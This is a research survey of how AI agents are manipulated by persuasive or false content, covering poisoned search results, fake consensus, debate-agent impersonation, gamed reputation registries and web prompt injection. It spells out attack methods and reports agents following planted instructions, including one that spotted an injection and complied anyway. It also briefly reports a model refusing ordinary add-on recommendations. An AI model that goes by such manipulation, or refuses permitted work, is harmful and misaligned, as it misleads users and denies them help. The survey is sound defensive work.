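Limits on an agent's actions worked best against planted instructions, but they don't stop an agent from choosing an overpriced printer because of its reviews. Semantic manipulation changes what the agent believes or which option it prefers, without giving an order that the model could refuse.

### What one sentence on a product page is worth

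In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents two product pages and asked them to put the better product in the basket. In some runs, software added a sentence below one product's title, for example that it was a best seller. They tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people choose between the same products.

The added sentence made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. The increase was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.4 for GPT-5. Cherep and colleagues stress that agents are much more sensitive than people, but for these sentences that was true of only eight of the 17 models. The most effective sentence presented the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a well-known review site.

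When the researchers gave both products the same price and rating, GPT-5's shift rose to 53.3 points. Choosing the promoted product does the user little harm if the two are otherwise equal, so a better measure is how much extra an agent will pay for it.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this with pairs of headphones and coffee machines matched on price, rating and specifications. They added a sales sentence to one product and raised its price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. If $S(g)$ is the share of trials in which a model chooses that product at a premium of $g$, the sentence's price-equivalent is

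$$\mathrm{PE}=\inf\{g: S(g)\le \tfrac12\},$$

the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time. The researchers balanced which product got the sentence and which came first.

At equal prices, six of the tested sentences or phrasings each won at least 95% of choices, so they looked equally strong. But their price-equivalents, the markups at which they still won half of choices, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller could charge about $291 for a $240 printer and still win half the time, without exceeding the manager's $300 limit. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o, so current agents may accept smaller markups.

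Some of these premiums came from wording alone. In one test, one product's page said that "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other's said that "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both statements give the same fact, but the first produced one of the largest premiums.

### Who wrote it, and what the agent read first

An attacker can also leave a text unchanged and attribute it to a different author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which named different authors or none. This gave $4\times 4{,}800\times 10=192{,}000$ ratings.

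With no author named, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered it for all four models. The largest overall drop was 6.18%, for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.43%, compared with 2.64% for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek gave one statement supporting Taiwan's independence a score of 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person, reasoning that a Chinese person should support Beijing's position. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the statements were attributed to a Chinese person. These ratings measure agreement with opinions, so they don't show how much a false byline would change a model's beliefs about a printer.

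Text unrelated to the task can also affect an agent's choices. Franklin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben-Zion and colleagues (2025) in which shopping agents read accounts of trauma before choosing groceries on a budget. The nutritional quality of their baskets fell, with large effects across models and budgets. A filter that checked only the grocery pages would not detect the trauma accounts.

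### One false page among many true ones

Many agents answer questions from a retrieval store, a collection of documents that software searches for relevant passages. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which a few planted documents, optimised for particular questions, reliably changed the answers. An attacker could plant such documents by uploading files to a company's wiki or publishing pages that get copied into the store.

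In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the same weakness in web search. They generated 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Several articles supported each true claim. The researchers then put one false article at the top of an agent's first search results.

With the false article, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The agents had no limit on searches, but GPT-5 made barely more tool calls with the false article (6.61 on average) than without it (6.45). The models also remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the correct answers could still be found.

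In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that run many searches and then write a long report. They tested two open-source agent programs and three models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on 100 research tasks. Adding a planted document raised the share of reports that endorsed its false conclusion from zero to 54.7%.

When three planted documents (the usual number in these tests) looked like academic papers, 61.0% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing made a larger difference. The rate was 40.5% when the false material arrived before the research began and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its report, too late for further searches to contradict it.

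Shah and Ozgur suspect that agents rely too much on the top search result, but they tested only that position. Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same result whether they placed false documents at the front of the results (66.2%) or at the back (64.5%). Moving a false page down the list may therefore help little if the agent still reads it.

### Forged authority and fake agreement

An attacker who controls several pages can make them appear to confirm one another. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this on 13 models in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), using 44 requests for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced one or three of ten search results with material promoting the attacker's product, and counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the product.

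| Attack | Average success, 13 models | Success against Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Command hidden in a page | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| False evidence hidden in the same place | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search summary of a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

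Across all the attacks, the success rate was 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. All three models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. These rates are for an attacker who can already get pages into the top ten results, which may be the hardest part of a real attack.

Success against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three, provided the sources looked different. Copies of the same source added almost nothing. Extra documents had little effect on Zhu and colleagues' open-source agents, with endorsement at 54.7% for one document and 61.0% for three, possibly because the documents all looked like papers from prestigious institutions and the first was often convincing enough. The pattern for Google's research agent, Gemini Deep Research, was closer to that for Gemini 3 Flash, with the rate rising from 27%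 with one document to 54% with three.

A failed attack can still influence an answer. When the pages cited one another, 15.0% of the answers that didn't recommend the product moved substantially towards the attacker's goal.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score had a drawback in another test, in which Chen and colleagues asked models to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. Claude rejected the fake add-on in all ten attacks, but in eight of ten tests without an attack it also rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using an add-on. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer in all ten tests without an attack, but in all ten attacks it recommended the fake add-on and gave the command to install it.

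### One agent posing as several

In some systems, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. This can correct one agent's mistake, but it also gives an attacker a way to mislead the whole group.

In *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025), the attacker takes over one of four debating agents with a planted instruction. That agent then writes its message as though several agents had independently reached the same wrong answer. The other three agents receive no planted instruction, but they read these false answers alongside the genuine ones.

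Cui and Du describe a group's safety margin as

$$e=(\text{agents with the right answer})-(\text{agents with a wrong answer}).$$

Each invented agent lowers this margin by one. In the tests, the group's accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of maths problems and from 86.67% to 46.67% on a set about logical fallacies. The attack remained strong when the attacker controlled one agent in six. These percentages suggest sets of only 15 or 30 questions, so the sizes of the drops are uncertain. The compromised agent also described its invented colleagues as especially capable, which put pressure on the group beyond the number of answers.

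Verified identity can help here. If each agent signs its answer and the software accepts one answer per agent, a single agent can't pass as three. It can still argue for a wrong answer under its own name, and an attacker who can register extra agents can still fill the group with them.

### Why filters and permission limits let it through

The claim that 10,000 customers chose a printer contains no instruction, so a filter for planted instructions has nothing to detect. A filter that checks only the wording also can't distinguish an honest seller from a dishonest one, because the wording is the same whether the claim is true or false.

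Training against planted instructions has a similar gap. In Chen and colleagues' tests, hidden false evidence worked about eight times as often on Gemini 3 Flash as a command hidden in the same places on the same pages. The model had apparently learned to disregard orders from web pages, but it still had to rely on them for facts.

Permission limits also fail, because an agent can make a bad choice without breaking any rule, such as buying an overpriced printer from an approved shop or recommending one in a report.

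Limits on an agent's actions do help when a false belief would lead to an unusual action. An agent that may install add-ons only from an approved list can't install a fake one, however many pages recommend it.

### Telling agents to check their sources

The simplest defence is to tell the agent to be sceptical. Chen and colleagues told agents, in an added prompt, to examine sources, compare them and watch for planted instructions. They based the prompt on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice. Zhu and colleagues told agents to treat information as unverified until primary or independent sources confirmed it. They also had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim.

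| Defence | Agents tested | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt (Chen and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| | MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Prompt (Zhu and colleagues) | DeerFlow with three models | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Second agent | Same | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Both | Same | 60–76% | 15–62% |

These defences help, but even in the best result for DeerFlow, one of the two open-source programs, 15% of reports endorsed a false conclusion. With the model Intern-S1-Pro, using both defences gave a worse result (62%) than using either alone. The second agent searched the same polluted collection as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

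The models could recognise these documents as misleading when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues had five models check every document using web search, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of these models later accepted false conclusions in their reports. Being able to check a claim therefore isn't enough if the agent doesn't do so at the right moment.

The software that runs the model also affects the result. When Chen and colleagues moved the models from a simple test program to OpenClaw, the success rate of pages from fake institutions rose by 31.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and fell by 11.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A firm would have to test the model together with the software that runs it.

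Telling an agent its principal's preferences can protect it from sales language. Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, and this nearly eliminated the effect of the added sentences. But agents followed such preferences too rigidly. When told that the user valued expert recommendations, they chose the recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and ratings. The manager would have to choose between an agent that ignores good advice and one that believes any seller who claims to have an expert's recommendation.

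### Source reputation, signatures and citations

Franklin and colleagues propose filters that assess a source before the agent reads it, and reputation scores for websites. According to Security Boulevard's *The Web Is Full of Traps*, the scores would reflect whether a site had hosted malicious content. Judging sources this way could keep an agent away from known fraudsters, but it wouldn't catch a false review on a reputable shop's website. A site with no history of malicious content may also publish false claims.

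A credibility check also has to assess more than presentation, because a filter that let through well-presented falsehoods and blocked poorly presented facts would do more harm than good. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes presumed credibility, based on general assumptions about a kind of source, from reputed credibility, based on what third parties report. The fake institutions in Chen and colleagues' tests exploited presumed credibility. *DeepStress* (2026) separately varies a search result's apparent trustworthiness, relevance and factual accuracy to find out which features agents respond to.

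Signed provenance would make the check more reliable. Provenance is a record of where content came from and how it was changed, and signing it makes tampering detectable. If Wirecutter signed its recommendations, an agent could check a seller's claim to be Wirecutter's top pick, which was the claim that influenced agents most in Cherep and colleagues' tests. The agent could also detect a page that falsely claimed to come from a university.

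A signature shows who published a claim, not whether it is true, so a newly invented "institute" can sign a false study. Germani and Spitale's results also suggest that a model that sees the author's nationality beside each claim may judge the claim by that instead of by the evidence. It may be safer for ordinary software to verify the source and give the model only the facts it needs, such as whether a quoted endorsement is genuine.

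Citations let a user check whether a source exists and supports the agent's claim. Franklin and colleagues propose citations that users can verify, but a correct citation may still lead to a page the attacker wrote. In Chen and colleagues' tests, pages that cited one another were the most effective attack on average. A user who followed the links would find each page apparently confirmed by another, and might not notice that all the links led back to one invented study.

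Chen and colleagues recommend that software track provenance, check whether sources are independent and verify chains of citations, but they tested none of these. Signed provenance and website reputation scores are also only proposals in this work, while the prompts and the second agent were tested.

### Ten sources, one vote each

Shah and Ozgur suggest making agents look for independent confirmation. One way to enforce this is to have a model answer from each source separately, then have ordinary software count the answers. This limits each page to one vote, whatever its wording, and prevents an impressive page from affecting how the model interprets the others.

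Suppose the manager's agent consults ten websites about whether a printer jams often, and it does. Let $r$ be the number of honest sites that lead to the right answer, $w$ the number of honest sites that lead to the wrong one, and $m$ the number of sites the seller controls. The right answer wins if

$$r>w+m.$$

If all the honest sites are right, the right answer wins by eight votes to two when the seller controls two of the ten sites, but loses by six votes to four when the seller controls six.

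Honest sites also make mistakes. The table gives the chance that the right answer gets a majority if each honest site independently leads to it 80% of the time and the seller's sites never do. A tie counts as no answer.

| Sites the seller controls | One vote per site | One vote per owner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 79.7% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 0% | 81.9% |

A seller with six sites wins every time if each site has a vote. If the software gives all six a single vote because they share an owner, the four honest sites outvote the seller about four times in five. The results in the last column therefore depend on knowing who owns each site. Verified identity can help group sites by owner, but a seller who can cheaply register six companies gets six votes again, which is the weakness described in the Sybil theorems.

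Honest sites may not be independent either. If all ten copy one press release that has an 80% chance of being right, their unanimous answer still has only an 80% chance of being right. The count can also fail if one model reads all ten pages and misunderstands the same phrase in each.

Voting suits questions with short answers that each source can provide. It would be hard to use on Shah and Ozgur's questions, because no single article contained a complete answer, and on Zhu and colleagues' long reports, because they combine many claims from many sources. None of these three search experiments tested a system that answered from each source separately.

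### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

If an agent gives a false answer, its operator needs to find and remove the document that caused the error before the agent uses it again. Franklin and colleagues cite RAGForensics, a system that traces poisoned answers to documents in a retrieval store. They also cite work that detects such answers with high accuracy from patterns of activity inside the model, which requires access to the model's internals.

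Tracing depends on someone noticing that an answer is wrong, and the model may be a poor judge of that. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of their own answers on a scale from 0 to 1. After successful attacks involving consumer products, the models rated their answers 0.609 on average, while a separate auditor that didn't know about the attacks rated the same answers 0.297.

If three pages support the same false claim, the agent may still repeat it after the operator deletes one. The operator would have to rerun the question with different combinations of pages removed, and correct any notes the agent had saved from the false answer.

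### Where persuasion ends

Sellers have always described their goods favourably, and a defence that blocked all persuasion would also block useful information. Cherep and colleagues describe their added sentences as attempts to influence agents, not to attack them. Buecheler and colleagues warn that a high price-equivalent doesn't prove a model is irrational. If 10,000 people really bought a printer, that is some evidence that it works, so a sensible buyer might pay a little more for it.

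The clearest test for unacceptable content is whether it is false. This test rules out fake reviews and forged endorsements, which others can in principle check. But it permits the phrase about nine out of ten buyers keeping the product, which was worth a large premium even though the competing page gave the same fact.

The seller's intention is a less useful guide, because a seller may try fifty descriptions and keep the one that sells best without ever learning why it worked. The agent may be responding to good information or to a quirk of its model, and the seller's intention is the same in both cases.

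A more practical test is to reword the content without changing its meaning and see whether the agent's choice changes. If it does, something other than the information affected the choice. A developer can run this test without knowing anything about the seller, and can treat a failure as a fault in the model. However, the test can't detect content that is true but selective. A page that lists only a printer's strengths may contain no false statements, and rewording it won't reveal the weaknesses it leaves out.

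The closest test of the harm that matters is whether the manager would accept the choice after learning what influenced it. One manager may be happy to pay more for a best seller, while another may want only the lowest running costs. Software can't apply this test to a purchase unless it knows the manager's priorities, and a request for "a laser printer for under $300" reveals very little about them.

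## Identity and reputation systems measured in use

An agent that can't judge a seller's claims could check records of how the seller treated earlier customers. The theorems on fake identities imply that such records will be of little use where new identities are almost free to create. Public registries of agents now exist, and researchers have begun to measure what they contain.

### A public registry for agents

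ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and their customers' feedback on a blockchain. It has three registries, and anyone can use it without permission. It launched on Ethereum on January 29, 2026.

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a token that its owner can transfer. The owner can attach the address of a registration file, which describes the agent and lists its services.
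- The Reputation Registry stores feedback as a number with two free-text labels for what the number measures. The software rejects feedback from the agent's registered owner or operator but accepts it from any other wallet, which is an account controlled by a private key.
- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback record up to May 13, 2026, on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains. They found no Validation Registry in operation on any of the three.

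| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never had a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

The standard has spread since then. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains on August 3, and Zhang and colleagues put the number of identities above 550,000 by October. These totals are approximate. Jin and colleagues found 40,591 identities on Base, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had counted there in May, even though the number of registrations should never fall. Jin and colleagues took their counts from a public summary service,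 while Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' event records.

### Registrations with nothing behind them

Many registrations are placeholders without a file. Owners can add the file later, but few do. Of the Ethereum owners who did, 92% added it within a day, so an agent that still has no file after a week will probably never have one.

On BNB Smart Chain, 83% of agents have a valid file, but only 4% declare a service. A single template, describing a trading agent, accounts for 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain. Even the figures for declared services may overstate the number of working agents, because a service listed in a file need not be running.

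Some of this is harmless, because reserving an identity for later is legitimate and platforms register agents in bulk for their users. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 to other addresses. But the number of registrations is a very poor measure of how many agents anyone could hire.

### Feedback without a transaction

A reviewer can attach a file with proof of payment or a link to a completed task, but the standard doesn't require this and almost nobody does it. Xiong and colleagues therefore also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment by the method used in x402, a protocol that lets agents pay small amounts automatically for web services. Those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid from a different wallet,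 so the lack of a payment doesn't prove that their reviews are false, but a reader has almost no way to tell which ones are true.

Attaching proof to a review helps less than expected because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, nearly all the x402 payments that reviewers cited went to one shared escrow account, so a payment alone didn't identify the agent that had done the work.

### The price of a false record

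Submitting one feedback record costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

One record can be enough, because the registry's own summary function takes a plain average and the software accepts numbers up to $10^{38}$ in either direction. If an agent has $n$ ratings with average $m$, a single rating of

$$v=(n+1)\tau-nm$$

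moves the average to any target $\tau$. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero.

Limiting ratings to 100 would stop this trick, but an attacker could still add

$$k=\left\lceil \frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau}\right\rceil$$

top ratings to reach $\tau$. Most agents have so few ratings that $k$ is tiny. To lift the average to 90, the median agent on each chain needed one extra rating of 100.

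Xiong and colleagues found that, among agents on Base with payments that could be traced to them, the median agent had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a false record. That is still very little money, and they did not test whether false ratings had led anyone to hire a bad agent.

The standard's designers had warned against plain averages. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, and other companies to build rating services on the raw feedback. But to choose reviewers, users need to know which ones are trustworthy, and the reviewer ratings the designers envisaged don't exist yet.

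The numbers also measure different things. Most ratings run from 0 to 100, but some run from 0 to 5, and more than 700 records on Base give an agent's revenue. An agent that earned $1,600 could therefore seem to have a rating of 1,600.

### Reviewers with a common source of money

A new wallet needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees, so someone has to fund it first. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers as a coordinated group if their wallets led back to the same origin, then recalculated agents' scores without those reviewers' feedback.

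| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The behaviour of some groups supports the suspicion. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through the same contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets showed no further activity. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers wrote 90 records about three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100.

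But a shared funder doesn't prove that a reviewer is fake. Two strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could lead back to the same wallet, and a company that tests agents might run many wallets from one budget. Xiong and colleagues report no error rate for their method, and Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe the groups as "candidate coordinated campaigns". The method can also miss coordinated groups if an attacker funds each wallet from a different source. Its main rule also ignores money that came from a smart contract. A smart contract funded the 80 wallets on Base, and the researchers found them by tracing the contract's operator.

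The scores suggest that the groups had different purposes. Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged feedback raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain. One group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 records on BNB Smart Chain, about three-quarters of the chain's feedback, and 73% of the group's scores were 70. Giving mostly 70s would be an odd way to promote an agent, so the group could be a careless automated rating service, not an attacker. Even then, its 20 wallets shouldn't count as 20 independent customers.

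On Base, 98.5% of the rated agents with no registration file had ratings from flagged reviewers. Customers could hardly have hired these agents, so the most likely explanation is automated posting.

### What repairs would cost newcomers

Xiong and colleagues proposed six repairs but did not test them or measure their effect on new agents. The drawbacks in the table follow from how each repair would work.

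| Proposed repair | Likely cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|
| Hide agents that fail a standard test for being active | It has to publish a valid file before customers can find it |
| Give each label a fixed unit and range | A new kind of service may have to wait for a suitable label |
| Use a median or trimmed average, cap each reviewer's influence, and favour scores backed by many proven customers | Its score carries little weight while it has few customers |
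| Tie feedback to a payment or a verified task | It has no rating before its first job, and free trials need another form of proof |
| Make influential feedback expensive, through a deposit or a weight based on payments | Its customers have to lock up money, or small customers count for less |
| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group | Real customers who got their money from the same platform may count as one |

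The first two repairs would take little effort and remove a lot of clutter, but they wouldn't stop a determined attacker. A median protects an established agent well, but if a new agent has only one honest review, a rival can control the median by adding two false ones.

Proof of payment is a weak safeguard by itself, because an attacker who pays its own wallet loses only the fee. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anduin* by simulating attacks on several ways of ranking sellers for 813 buyers, using data from 66 million x402 payments. When the ranking added up what similar buyers had spent with each seller, an attacker could reach first place for about two cents.

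Their alternative adapts the maximum-flow rule to payments, starting from the buyer's own spending. Suppose the manager's agent already pays a data provider. The software finds other customers of that provider and checks which sellers they also pay. To fake such a customer, an attacker has to send real money to a provider the agent already uses. Ramji and colleagues proved that an attacker who spends $m$ dollars this way can't give its own seller a score above $m$, however many wallets it creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't own any of the providers the buyer already pays.

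Under the best formula, reaching first place for all 813 buyers cost $8,259, or 20% of those buyers' total spending, compared with $358 under an ordinary rule that counts similar customers. Reaching first place for only the biggest buyer cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The best formula also put the seller a buyer chose next in first place 22.8% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. This shows that the formula predicts buyers' choices, but not that it finds good sellers.

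The protection again disadvantages newcomers. A new seller has no score until a customer with the right connections pays it, and a buyer with no past payments gets no seller ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers, which someone has to draw up.

### A good record in a different skill

Another way to help newcomers is to let a good record in one skill count towards a related one. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, tested whether this is safe. They took published results for 14 agents on 168 tasks involving seven apps, including a phone, a notes app and a payment service, and simulated attacks using these results. The agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier.

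Choosing the best agent for each app instead of one agent for everything would have raised the success rate from 48.8% to 54.2%. But an agent may have little or no record with a particular app. If it has done $n_p$ phone tasks with average score $s_p$ and $n_q$ note tasks with average score $s_q$, its estimated phone score is

$$\hat s_p=\frac{n_p s_p+\beta n_q s_q}{n_p+\beta n_q},$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the notes record counts. Xia and Wang used $\beta=0.1$, which sounds cautious. But if the agent has never tried a phone task, $n_p=0$, everything except $s_q$ cancels, and the estimate is simply its notes score. One successful note task therefore gives it a perfect phone score.

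In the simulation, an agent with perfect results on note tasks but no ability to do phone tasks took over the phone tasks. The shortfall compared with the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Limiting the number of note tasks that counted didn't help, because one was enough. Capping the borrowed score also failed. Allowing borrowing only between correlated skills failed because note and phone results were strongly correlated among the honest agents.

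The repair that worked let an agent borrow from another skill only after trying the skill in question at least once, which brought the shortfall back to zero. But an attacker can get around it by failing one phone task on purpose. After one failure, 64 successful note tasks were enough to win the phone work again, since the formula gives $6.4/7.4\approx 0.86$. They weren't enough after two or more failures, but an attacker has no reason to fail twice.

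Xia and Wang consider this a steep price, but it may not be in markets like those on Base, where Jin and colleagues found that the average x402 payment was about five cents. Requiring more phone attempts before borrowing would raise the price, but it would also hurt honest newcomers. An agent that is excellent with notes but has never had a phone job would get no credit for its record, which is the problem borrowing was meant to help with.

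### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, vote and earn "karma" from one another. In early 2026 it advertised 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found that the site's database was open to anyone on the internet. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the database listed about 17,000 human owners, or roughly 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast someone could register agents, so a short program could have created millions.

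The site also couldn't verify whether an "agent" was an AI system or a person with a script. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). The figures support the claim about fleets, but they don't show how many posts people wrote themselves or how many of the 1.5 million agents were ever active. The 17,000 owner accounts had no identity checks, so the number of separate people could be lower.

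A reputation system needs a secure database as well as scarce identities. Moltbook's karma scores were threatened by fake registrations and also by its database, which exposed every agent's secret keys. An outsider could have posted as any agent, including those with the most karma, and could also edit existing posts. Wiz reported the problem on January 31, and the next day Moltbook closed the last gap Wiz had found, but Wiz questions whether anyone can rely on the posts, votes and scores from before then.

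### How organisations identify their agents

Blockchain registries are unusually easy to study because anyone can read every record. But they are open markets that deliberately have no gatekeeper, whereas most companies run their agents on private systems where an administrator decides who gets an account. The share of suspicious reviewers on Base is therefore weak evidence of how many fake agents are in a company's own directory.

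In a survey cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. Others let agents use credentials that belong to people. These figures are self-reported and come from a single survey, so they give only a rough idea of adoption. Companies may take these shortcuts partly because they have so many identities to manage. Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human one. Non-human identities include ordinary programs as well as agents.

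A firm whose agents share one key can't tell which of them made a payment, or cut one off without stopping the rest.

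## Attacks on agents in real use, and what operators do about them

Attacks on working agents are harder to count than suspicious reviews on a blockchain, because no public ledger records the attacks. Researchers instead count text planted on web pages, alarms from security products, and incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

### Planted text on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections. These appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites), or one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

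They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected to the internet. They had searched both services for the phrases, so these results don't help to estimate how common injections are. The table groups all 15,387 injections by aim, and some have more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make an AI system produce garbage or break down | 8,894 | 1,864 |
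| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the injections seem to have been written with little effort. The most common wording just told the reader to return random numbers, and a filter that knew only 54 templates would catch 95% of the injections.

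The website's operator had planted the injected text in about 80% of cases. Comments and other user contributions accounted for 1.4%. A signature from the site would therefore usually confirm that the injected text came from the site.

Khodayari and colleagues tested how often such text works by taking 100 of the injections and asking 13 models to summarise the pages, each in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small open models and 0.6% for commercial ones. Plain text had the highest rate of the four formats, at 3.9%, probably because stripping out a page's code also removes the signs that a sentence was invisible to people. In six runs, a model detected the planted instruction but still followed it. The study tested only summarising, so it doesn't show how often live agents with payment tools followed such instructions.

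Google ran a similar search on several editions of the same archive, using Gemini to sort the matches before people reviewed them. Most were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, promotion, or attempts to keep agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these mostly looked like experiments by individual site owners. Malicious matches increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

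A newer search covered HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, checked 217 million responses from September 2026. She found 7,959 sites with a header aimed at AI systems, but only 30 had headers containing injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. Most of the other sites' headers pointed agents to files written for them. Her company, Signals Corps, later examined one type of these files on 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts.

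Andrews also tested three Claude models on headers she wrote herself. The models didn't act on the headers by default, but they complied in seven of nine runs when the prompt included an instruction to follow the website's directions. This is another example of the problem with action-open requests, because the user has let the website decide what the agent does.

### Signs of more serious attackers

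*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Another company, Forcepoint, confirmed ten cases aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing API keys, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains and suspect organised tooling. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither they nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

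Criminals have also begun to sell prompt injection tools. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports subscriptions advertised on closed forums from about $150 a month. The advertisements don't prove that the tools work, but they suggest that the sellers expect customers.

Security companies can also monitor the text that reaches their customers' AI systems. Check Point Research reported in July 2026 that its detection rate for long malicious prompts had risen about fivefold between March and May, to nearly 1% of what it observed. The rate for short prompts had barely changed. Planted instructions usually arrive inside long documents or web pages, so the company takes the rise as a sign that indirect injection is becoming an operational threat.

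That is plausible, but the figure counts alarms, and a long document gives a detector more text to misjudge. If the detector wrongly flagged even half a percent of long prompts, false alarms would make up at least half of a 1% detection rate. The company also sells protection against these attacks. The increase may still be real, but the figure is much weaker evidence of it than a count of confirmed attacks would be.

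The same company found that attackers in late 2025 most often wanted an agent to reveal its standing instructions, which can help them plan a further attack. Rojas-Carulla writes in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that his team's analysis for that period drew on protected systems and on Gandalf: Agent Breaker, a game in which people practise attacking agents. The game's players may have different goals from real attackers.

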